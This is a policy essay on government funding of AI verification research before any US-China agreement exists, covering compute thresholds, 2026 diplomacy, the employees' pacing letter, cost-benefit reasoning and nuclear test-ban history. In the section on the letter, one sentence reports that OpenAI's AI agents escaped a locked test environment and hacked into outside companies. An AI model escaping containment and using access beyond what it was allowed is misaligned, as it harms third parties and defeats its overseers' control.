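# Government funding of AI verification research before international agreements exist

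## What AI verification is and why governments are being asked to fund it now

AI verification means checking whether a party keeps to an agreed rule on artificial intelligence, using evidence that the party cannot easily fake. The party being checked is called the prover, and the party doing the checking is called the verifier. In an agreement between two states, each would normally be both. Verification research means designing, building and testing the tools and procedures for these checks. As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how far or how fast states develop AI, but researchers, companies and more than a thousand company employees want governments to support this research before one exists.

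*Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains that verification matters because a country may refuse to bind its own companies unless it can see that its rivals are binding theirs. The paper adds that a good scheme has to demonstrate compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets, which makes the problem hard.

People often use the word "verification" for something else, namely testing whether a model is safe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do that kind of work. They probe a model to find out whether, say, it would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and what they learn concerns the model. Verification concerns conduct. A state could train a harmless model in breach of an agreement, or a dangerous one in full compliance with it. The two activities meet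 where a rule refers to a test. If only models that have passed certain tests may run in a data centre, someone has to check that the model running there is the one that passed. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, lists that among the claims its tools might one day prove. (Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a stake in the demand for it.)

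### One rule and two rivals

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every AI training run above a set size. This is about as modest as a rule on AI development could be, since it only requires reporting, but compliance is still hard to check.

Training is the making or improving of a model. Inference is running a finished model to get answers. Both consume compute, the computing power that comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers usually measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, which is roughly

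number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds.

As an illustration, suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so the run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A state with 29,000 such chips could finish in 100 days, while a state with 1,000 would need almost eight years, by which time the model would hardly be worth having. Newer chips reduce these numbers, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The two states would therefore have to revisit their threshold, but a breach worth committing would still require a lot of hardware.

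Data centres and chips are easier to observe than code. Tens of thousands of chips draw tens of megawatts and need a large building with a substation and a cooling plant. A handful of firms make the most advanced chips, and their sales leave records. Code has no such footprint, and anyone with a copy can make another in seconds. A state can therefore learn something about a rival's compute through national technical means. These are its own tools for monitoring from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and they don't require the rival's cooperation.

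A satellite can find a data center but cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. Even an inspector standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Each of the two states would worry that the other had undeclared data centres large enough for a training run above the threshold. Each would also worry that the other was misusing its declared sites. An operator might say that chips were doing inference when they were training, or might split one large run into pieces that each stayed under the threshold.

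Each state would also want to protect its models' weights (the numbers that make up a finished model, which a thief could copy), its training code and data, its customers' records, and whatever its armed forces and intelligence services run on the same kind of chip. A state that accuses its rival of concealing a site may reveal how good its own satellites are. The best evidence is often the very information a state wants to keep secret. A complete record of a training run, for example, would prove the run's size but also reveal how the model was trained.

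*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements of this sort under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing dedicated hardware. It is much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. The lead time of a few years is the main argument for starting early, because a government that waits for a treaty text may have no way to check compliance with it. However, the estimate comes from people who work on verification, and Amodo's account of the field describes pilots and testbeds rather than finished systems.

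### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China talk about AI more than they did a year ago but have agreed on little. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Zhu reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). At their next summit, in Washington in late September, they added a hotline. The White House described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's State Council announced the same two things in nearly the same words but kept the term "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation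 On AI* (2026).

The hotline may prove useful, but it relies on states to volunteer bad news, and neither side can use it to find out what the other has chosen to withhold. Two days before the leaders met again in November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

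On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for evaluating advanced models before release. This is testing, as defined above, rather than verification. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow development.

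Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The same day, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. This is the closest the meetings have come to a rule, and it is close to the area where Harack and colleagues think verification faces the worst political obstacles. Neither government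 has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a proposed "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

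Washington and Beijing have both cited doubts about the other as a reason for caution. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." In a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks, China's state broadcaster demanded that the United States first prove its rules work equally well against its own companies. Both remarks appear in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Verification can show whether a rival keeps a promise, but it could only partly address these doubts because it cannot get the rival to make one.

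### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The request that put these tools on the political agenda came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government, on 28 July 2026. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. An early version of the letter had 1,171 signatures. Nolan (2026) reported a higher count the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by September it had passed 1,300. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

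They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. But competition deters every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. An agreement solves this problem only if each party can check that the others are keeping to it.

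The letter's only request is for the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means moderating the speed of work on the most capable models without necessarily stopping it. The signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down today, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

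The letter leaves out a lot, perhaps on purpose. The signatories do not say what pacing would consist of, how much it would slow development, what would trigger it or who would decide. They name no other country, no agency and no sum of money, and "support" could mean a research budget or just a public endorsement. The word "verification" does not appear in the letter, but others have inferred a need for it. Experts told Nolan that the companies want government-backed guidance that can verify that a slowdown is happening, and Amodo presents its own products as an answer to the letter. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. These inferences are reasonable, since nobody can pace frontier development among rivals without some way of checking on them, but a government could do what the letter asks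 without funding any verification research.

### The companies and Amodei's position on China

The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape its language, so the employees' petition is closer to a company position than its form suggests. Anthropic has also said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Neither company has adopted a formal pause, though both paused training on new models after the summer's incidents and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

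Amodei (2026) has gone furthest in saying what pacing might involve. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei calls the first step the key one for making pacing commitments verifiable. That may be right within one country, but it would not be enough in the running example, because a rival state has little reason to trust evaluators invited by the prover.

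Amodei (2026) takes a firmer line on China in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Amodei welcomes the September hotline but considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. In an essay on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead, and credits export controls with defending their advantage in compute. Under this approach, Washington would be asking Beijing to accept limits, and perhaps inspectors, while working to keep Beijing behind. Beijing might still agree if it fears an uncontrolled American model more than it resents the export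 controls, but nothing in the year's summits shows that it does.

The companies' interests also deserve some suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason for governments not to let the companies design the rules or check compliance with them, but it has less bearing on whether verification tools are worth having.

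### What a government has to settle

A government that takes the request seriously first has to decide whether early funding is worth it. The tools could take years to build, and the agreement might never come or might take a form the tools do not fit. If the money is worth spending, someone has to decide which rules to make checkable, which agencies should pay, how much to share with allies and with the rival, and who should try to break the resulting tools. Sceptics and supporters of pacing also worry equally about whether a state that pays for the means of checking a limit commits itself to accepting one.

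## Deciding whether to fund the research before an agreement

Supporters make four main arguments for funding verification research before an agreement exists, and there is a serious reply to each. Sceptics also object to the whole idea, and one of their worries is that better tools could make an agreement less likely.

### A wider range of possible deals

IFP starts from what two governments could check today. With present tools, IFP thinks, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. States tend to resist inspectors, and a shutdown throws away everything useful the chips were doing. Finer tools would let the two sides forbid a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone. IFP concludes that research would enlarge the set of agreements open to them, and warns that without it "pacing" could turn into "a euphemism for pausing". (The argument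 concerns deals between states. Within one country, IFP accepts, the threat of legal action may be enough already.)

The best reply comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), who support the research. They argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often stand in for missing technology. For example, a verifier could locate a rival's chips by having each chip respond to signals from servers around the world, because the delay in its response shows roughly how far away it is. But this requires chips that can protect a secret key from a hostile state. The low-tech alternative, which states could start using immediately, is for inspectors to visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none of them leaves.

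Scher and Thiergart also like the idea of capping data flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep its fast internal links, but its outside connection could carry only text answers to customers, not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need to enter the building but not read any code. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do it very soon.

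This shows that IFP presents the choice too starkly. But each of these substitutes makes up for missing technology with more intrusive access. The two rivals who agreed to declare their large training runs would have to let each other's inspectors mount cameras in buildings that may also serve their armed forces. Even then, to learn what the chips were computing, the inspectors might have to re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The first argument therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that some agreements are possible without new tools, but the research would make them easier to accept.

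### Research time and warning time

The second argument is that the tools take years to build, but governments might have only months if a crisis made them want an agreement.

There is decent evidence that verification research is slow. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research before they can be used, and that some of this work has to happen in sequence, so extra money cannot speed it up much. One of their more promising candidates is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors what the chip does. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In August 2026 IFP found that most of the promising verification technologies still had no working prototype.

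It is harder to say how much warning a crisis would give. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put the full automation of AI research at around 2028, and a simple forecast by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A two-year project that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2028, which would be late if the company leaders are right but would leave some time if METR's date is closer.

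Very few people work on AI verification. IFP puts the number at "barely 50" worldwide and calls even that optimistic. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), estimates that there are about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects. The two head counts differ partly because Milton's includes only full-time engineers. He also estimates that total spending so far on technical research aimed at international coordination is below £15 million, and may be as low as £5–10 million.

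Both sets of figures come from advocates. Milton runs Amodo and admits to "talking our own book" in urging the UK government to pay for this work. IFP wants the US government to set up a verification consortium. Advocates gain from making a field look neglected, so the true numbers could well be higher, but the field would still be tiny even if they were several times higher. IFP says that a single rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million and that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. On Milton's figures, all spending so far might just about cover the equipment for one good test site.

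The first few million dollars would probably achieve a lot, but 15 engineers cannot sensibly spend $100 million in a year, and training more of them takes time. Some funders may have looked at the field and decided against it, so its small size does not prove that they overlooked it. Milton blames a first-mover problem and the bystander effect, in which everyone waits for somebody else to act. That seems plausible for a product whose main customers would be governments that have not yet asked for it.

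One objection to funding the research early is that a frightened government can move quickly. After a serious incident, money, chips and engineers might become available within weeks, and the AI systems that had shortened the warning time could also write much of the software. IFP also describes a fallback in which intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking from outside if states needed a deal before the tools were ready. The objection is good for software but weaker for hardware, which somebody has to manufacture and install. It is weaker still for convincing a rival's security service that a foreign device in its data centre is harmless, which is slow work. A government that accepts the argument from lead times should therefore start with the hardware and the joint work with rivals.

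### Option value

Option value is what it is worth to be able to choose later, whether or not one ever makes the choice. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, build a whole strategy for governing AI around it. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the ability to regulate well if they ever have to. They make four assumptions:

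1. There is a real possibility that AI at least as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good and harm will come of it, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably come under some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the necessary capacity, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

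A preview version of the essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of such AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published version leaves it out, which improves the argument because someone pessimistic about AI can now accept every premise.

Winter and Bullock conclude from these assumptions that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on keeping their options open. They write that even if a given measure has a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

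Verification research is only a partial fit for this money. Winter and Bullock mostly recommend things a government can do at home, such as reporting rules, whistleblower protections, model testing and better hiring. Once a government has built that capacity, it can use it whenever it likes. But a verification tool is useful in an agreement only if the rival government, in Beijing or Washington, accepts it too.

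If the stakes are large enough, the reasoning in the 95% passage would also justify funding nearly any project with a small chance of helping, including all the projects that compete for the same engineers. So a government can't use it to decide whether to spend its next $50 million on verification or on cyber defence. The reasoning also assumes that wasted money is the worst outcome, but some of the measures might do harm.

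Elsewhere in the essay, Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators with hammers may "hallucinate nails", meaning that they may imagine problems that call for their powers. They call this a legitimate concern and answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators. Bullock (2026) repeats in a shorter article that nobody can promise new powers will never be abused. The corresponding fear about verification is that a state able to check compliance with limits will be more inclined to accept them.

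A more modest version of the argument is more convincing. IFP asks that near-term measures either cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks turn out to be small. A few years of research could meet that standard, but an "almost unlimited" programme would not.

### Uses outside an agreement

Some of the tools might be useful even without an agreement, because anyone who relies on somebody else's chips could use proof of what those chips have run. Milton gives the example of customers who want to know that the model answering them is the one they are paying for. IFP suggests that AI companies could use the tools among themselves, for security measures that are too costly for one company alone but worthwhile if all adopt them. For instance, they might prove to each other that none of them was training models on research into making viruses more dangerous, without revealing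 their training data. Scher and Thiergart add that many of the methods would help a government check on companies at home.

If these uses are so valuable, it isn't clear why customers aren't already paying for them. Supporters of the research disagree about its commercial prospects. Milton thinks the technology may end up in every AI data centre in the world and make its suppliers very valuable, while IFP thinks it is too far from commercial use for industry to develop without help. If Milton is right, private investors should be willing to cover more of the cost. If IFP is right, the commercial benefits are distant and a government shouldn't count on them.

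Customers and rival states also need different products. A customer mostly worries about a supplier that cuts corners, and will usually trust the company that made the chip. A rival state must plan for an intelligence service that can take the chip apart in a laboratory, and it may suspect the chip maker as well. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the security features of existing chips would hold up against such an attacker, so a tool could succeed commercially and still be no use for arms control. Some of the early work, such as proving which model is running, is useful to both groups, and a government can fairly count the side benefits of that work.

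### The missing political will

Many people would say that the obstacle to an agreement is political and that better verification tools won't remove it. On 8 September, for example, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States can't pause because China won't. The Center for American Progress points out that this could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change Washington's calculation or that Washington would keep going regardless. President Trump's statements support the second reading. He has resisted calls to slow down, arguing that this would help China catch up, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*. At the September summit, according to ChinaTechNews.com, he expressed reluctance to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

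*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal.

Verification does nothing about a president who wants to stay ahead or a Chinese leadership that refuses to stay behind, and people who work on it know this. Scher and Thiergart simply assume "substantial political will" at the outset. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, likewise assumes that the two sides share an interest in being warned about each other's progress, and says plainly that verification cannot create such an interest. (Daley is chief AI officer at Western University in Canada.)

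Still, governments can change their minds faster than engineers can build hardware. According to the Center for American Progress, an administration clearly biased against regulation took only a few months in 2026 to create a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. It also kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Treasury Secretary Bessent told reporters on 20 September that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In early October he still criticised AI "alarmism" but accepted a need to "prepare for every occasion", according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

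None of this amounts to support for limits. But the US government's views in December 2026 are a poor guide to its views in 2029, when research that starts now might produce results. Scher and Thiergart believe that effective verification has helped bring about past agreements, so progress on verification might also affect the politics a little. The lack of political will is a good reason to think an agreement unlikely, but it would be a decisive reason against funding only if the chance of an agreement were close to zero or the research were very expensive.

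### Tools that go out of date

A government could also fund tools that work but turn out to check the wrong thing. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms each year halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. A training run that takes 29,000 chips for 100 days today would need only about 3,600 chips three years later. Scher and Thiergart already worry about sites with around 5,000 chips, because several of them could work together over a network on one large run. A verifier whose tools were designed to find huge clusters would have to watch many ordinary-looking data centres.

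Daley adds that a limit on training may stop being an effective limit on what AI models can do. Some models gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, without any new training run. A state could therefore comply fully with a training limit and still surprise its rival with its models' abilities.

Lawmakers have had this problem before. Winter and Bullock describe SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but if it had become law, its threshold would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on.

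This objection is strong against some research but weak against the rest. A detector tuned to the power use of today's training runs may be worthless in three years. A casing that reveals tampering, or a reliable way for a chip to sign a record of its work, should be useful under many different rules. Even these durable parts will need maintenance, because people will keep learning new ways to defeat them. IFP compares verification developers to software developers, who must keep fixing their products as attackers find new holes. A government should therefore budget for upkeep as well as the first working version.

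### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

The most interesting objection to funding the research is that it could succeed technically and make an agreement less likely. The objection builds on political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare, which Daley summarises. A state has to see enough of its rival to judge whether the rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. Sometimes no level of transparency is both enough for the state checking compliance and safe enough for the state being checked, so they don't reach a deal, even if both would prefer one.

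The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted activities share a building. In an example Daley borrows from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, a missile silo is large, fixed in place and fairly easy to recognise. A fermenter, however, might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. AI data centres are as hard to hide as a silo, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. An inspector who checked the size of a training run there could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

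Research should let the verifier learn more about compliance and less about everything else, but Daley calls this "only half of the ledger". Better analysis also lets the verifier extract more from the same data, including secrets. A long series of statements saying only that a laboratory was within its limits might reveal the timing of its experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use, those statements might show when the next model was due. The prover also has to consider what its rival could extract from the same records years later, with better AI.

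A made-up example shows how better verification software could prevent a deal. Suppose transparency is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, the verifier needs at least 60 to feel sure, and the prover can safely allow up to 65. A deal at 62 would suit both. With much better software, the verifier needs only 45, but it can also find more secrets in what it sees, so the prover feels safe only up to 40. No level of transparency now suits both. If the prover's limit had fallen only to 55, there would have been more room for a deal than before. Whether the research leaves more or less room for a deal depends on which of the two figures it lowers more.

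Daley thinks that fear of spying and demands for proof can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts the data it shares, which makes its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite this uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because it makes stored data more revealing and keeps changing what the verifier needs to look for.

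Nobody can test this argument yet because no AI verification regime exists, but the mechanism is believable and bears on what to fund. Daley wants governments to pay for what the article calls "filterability", the prover's ability to check for itself what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, not to stop the research. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small tasks, but nobody knows whether anyone could do this across a whole regime against a hostile state. A government that paid only for better sensors might well make its position worse.

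### A break-even calculation

It helps to put the arguments into one rough formula. A government should fund the research if

p × q × V − r × H > C

Here p is the chance that governments come to want an agreement, q is the chance that the research then enables one they could not otherwise have reached, and V is the value of that agreement. r is the chance that the research does harm, H is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of the programme.

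To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose C is $100 million, p is 10% and q is 5%. Then p × q is 0.5%, and if there is no risk of harm, V has to exceed $100 million ÷ 0.005, or $20 billion. That is less than 0.1% of annual US GDP. Anyone who thinks an agreement might prevent a serious catastrophe will find a value that large easy to believe.

The answer is quite sensitive to the assumptions, however:

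| Change to the example | V must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $20 billion |
| p is 30% and q is 15% | $2.2 billion |
| Other uses return $60 million of the cost | $8 billion |
| A 1% chance of $10 billion in harm | $40 billion |
| A 1% chance of $100 billion in harm | $220 billion |

Each dollar of expected harm adds $200 to the value the agreement must have, because the benefit arrives only once in 200 cases. If the harm H could be as large as the benefit V, the left side of the formula becomes (0.5% − r) × V, and once r reaches 0.5%, no value of V is high enough to justify the funding. Higher stakes then increase the harm as well as the benefit, so they can justify the spending only if the benefit is more likely than the harm. Winter and Bullock's 5% chance of success is ten times the 0.5% in this example, and their calculation leaves out harm.

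A faulty tool could do harm by certifying a cheating rival as compliant, so that the other side slowed down alone. The tools could also leak military secrets, or a sensor programme could set off Daley's loop and spoil a deal that states could otherwise have reached. Nearly all of these harms would arise when states install the tools or negotiate over them. Engineers testing a device on their own government's hardware run little risk of causing them, so r × H should be small at first and grow later.

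That is a good reason to pay in stages. Suppose the government spends $10 million on a first stage and spends the other $90 million only if the results are good, which has a 30% chance of happening. The expected cost falls from $100 million to $37 million. If the first stage never rejects a tool that would have worked, and the delay does no harm, V now has to exceed only $7.4 billion.

But delay probably does make the research less valuable, since the tools might arrive after the crisis. How much delay a government should accept depends on how much it thinks an agreement is worth. If an agreement is worth $20 billion, and still leaving harm aside, staging is the better choice unless the delay cuts q from 5% to below about 1.9%. At $100 billion, that threshold rises to about 4.4%. People who think an agreement would be extremely valuable therefore have reason to start the slow hardware work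 immediately, alongside the small test, while those who doubt it can reasonably run the test first and wait for the results.

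## Learning from verification research that came before arms control treaties

Governments have funded verification research before agreements existed, mostly to prepare for limits on nuclear testing. People who want the same for AI often cite these programmes, and Amodo names two as its inspiration. This section covers them in some detail because short accounts often get the order of events wrong and leave out the failures.

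Much of the history concerns a single technical problem, which was how to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes at a long distance. Anyone who wanted to ban all nuclear tests had to solve it. A nuclear explosion in the air or the sea is fairly easy to detect, but one deep underground shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, and there are thousands of earthquakes a year.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

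From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and five other countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. Their governments paid for little more than seven weeks of meetings. The scientists didn't have much to go on. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that there had been only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

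The experts nevertheless agreed that a good monitoring system was feasible. They recommended 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, and expected this network to identify 90% of events as large as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on their report, and talks began on 31 October. By January 1959 the technical agreement was breaking down. New American underground tests suggested that far more earthquakes looked like small explosions than the experts had thought, and that the network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

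When the scientists met again late in 1959, they split along national lines, as the historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes. Both sides had the same measurements from the same explosions. The Americans used all of them and related seismic magnitude M to yield Y in kilotons by

M = 3.65 + log Y

The Soviets threw out readings they considered unreliable and got

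M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For the largest explosion in the series, at 19 kilotons, the two formulas give similar magnitudes, about 4.9 and 5.1. For a 1-kiloton explosion, they give 3.65 and 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, this gap of half a magnitude led the Americans to conclude that 25,000 earthquakes a year were large enough to be mistaken for a 1-kiloton test, while the Soviets said 3,000.

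The Soviet optimism was closer to the truth, though neither side could have proved it in 1959. That year, the American seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes annually in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales say the real number was about zero.

Five years after the conference, the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground tests. The conference did not oblige anyone to stop testing, and all three tested heavily in the two months before the talks opened. But Eisenhower had announced that the United States would stop for a year once talks began, as long as the Soviets did too. That pause lasted nearly three years. According to Richards and Zavales, the American weapons laboratories could not even buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test. Meanwhile,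 the Soviet Union was preparing a large series of tests, which it began in September 1961.

The Americans and Soviets had also misunderstood each other about the purpose of the conference. Eisenhower had written to Khrushchev that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would automatically follow, while the Americans meant that the studies would show whether a treaty was possible. A government that funds verification research today could easily give a rival the same wrong impression.

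### Project Vela

The Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA and now DARPA, ran the largest of these programmes, Vela. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives its starting date as 2 September 1959, almost four years before the 1963 treaty. At that time, the aim was still to ban all nuclear tests. DARPA's web page *Vela* is misleading about the dates because it describes the programme as developing sensors to support the 1963 treaty.

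Vela grew out of the dispute over the new American data. A White House panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions. Until then the United States had spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. Congress provided the seismology money, and by 1970 the total had reached $202 million. The National Research Council's yearly figures for ARPA add up to another $262 million from 1970 to 1987. These sums are not adjusted for inflation, and $18 million in 1960 would be roughly $200 million today.

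This was a 25-fold increase for a field that existed at only a few dozen institutions. It is some evidence that a tiny field, such as AI verification, can absorb money quickly. But much of the money went on equipment, including a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, which needed fewer new experts than a research programme of the same cost would have.

Vela produced useful results within three years. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, compared with earlier estimates of 100. Putting seismometers down deep boreholes made signals five to ten times clearer against the background noise. But seismologists estimated that one American test explosion, which was about 350 metres down, was 130 kilometres deep, an error that would have led them to classify it as an earthquake.

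The most important discovery, a way to distinguish earthquakes from explosions, came too late for the negotiations. Seismic waves travel both through the earth's interior and along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. Seismologists were only starting to establish this in 1963. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the US government had wanted in 1963.

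The Partial Test Ban Treaty contains no verification provisions, and the parties relied on national technical means. Vela's satellites, the first pair of which was launched in October 1963, helped to watch for tests in space and the atmosphere, so DARPA's description is fair for that part of the programme. Vela's seismologists worked on detecting underground tests, which no treaty covered until 1996, 37 years after the programme began.

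Vela did little to restrain the United States, which resumed testing once the voluntary pause ended and tested underground after 1963. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Verification research can also appeal to people who don't much like arms control. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, made better monitoring one of their conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty, along with a large underground testing programme.

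Verification research can also look like weapons research. Vela's planners wanted to set off small nuclear explosions to calibrate their instruments, and the Soviets objected that these might help the Americans develop weapons. The concern had some basis, since the Pentagon planned to add experiments on weapons effects. The United States postponed the explosions indefinitely because the two sides could not agree on safeguards.

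### Seven inspections or three

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing mainly over how much monitoring a comprehensive test ban would require. Daley writes that Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three. Richards and Zavales write that Washington wanted eight to ten inspections and Moscow offered two or three. They give seven and three as the American and Soviet figures for automatic recording stations on Soviet territory. In either account, the two governments were much closer than in 1961, when the Americans had asked for twenty inspections.

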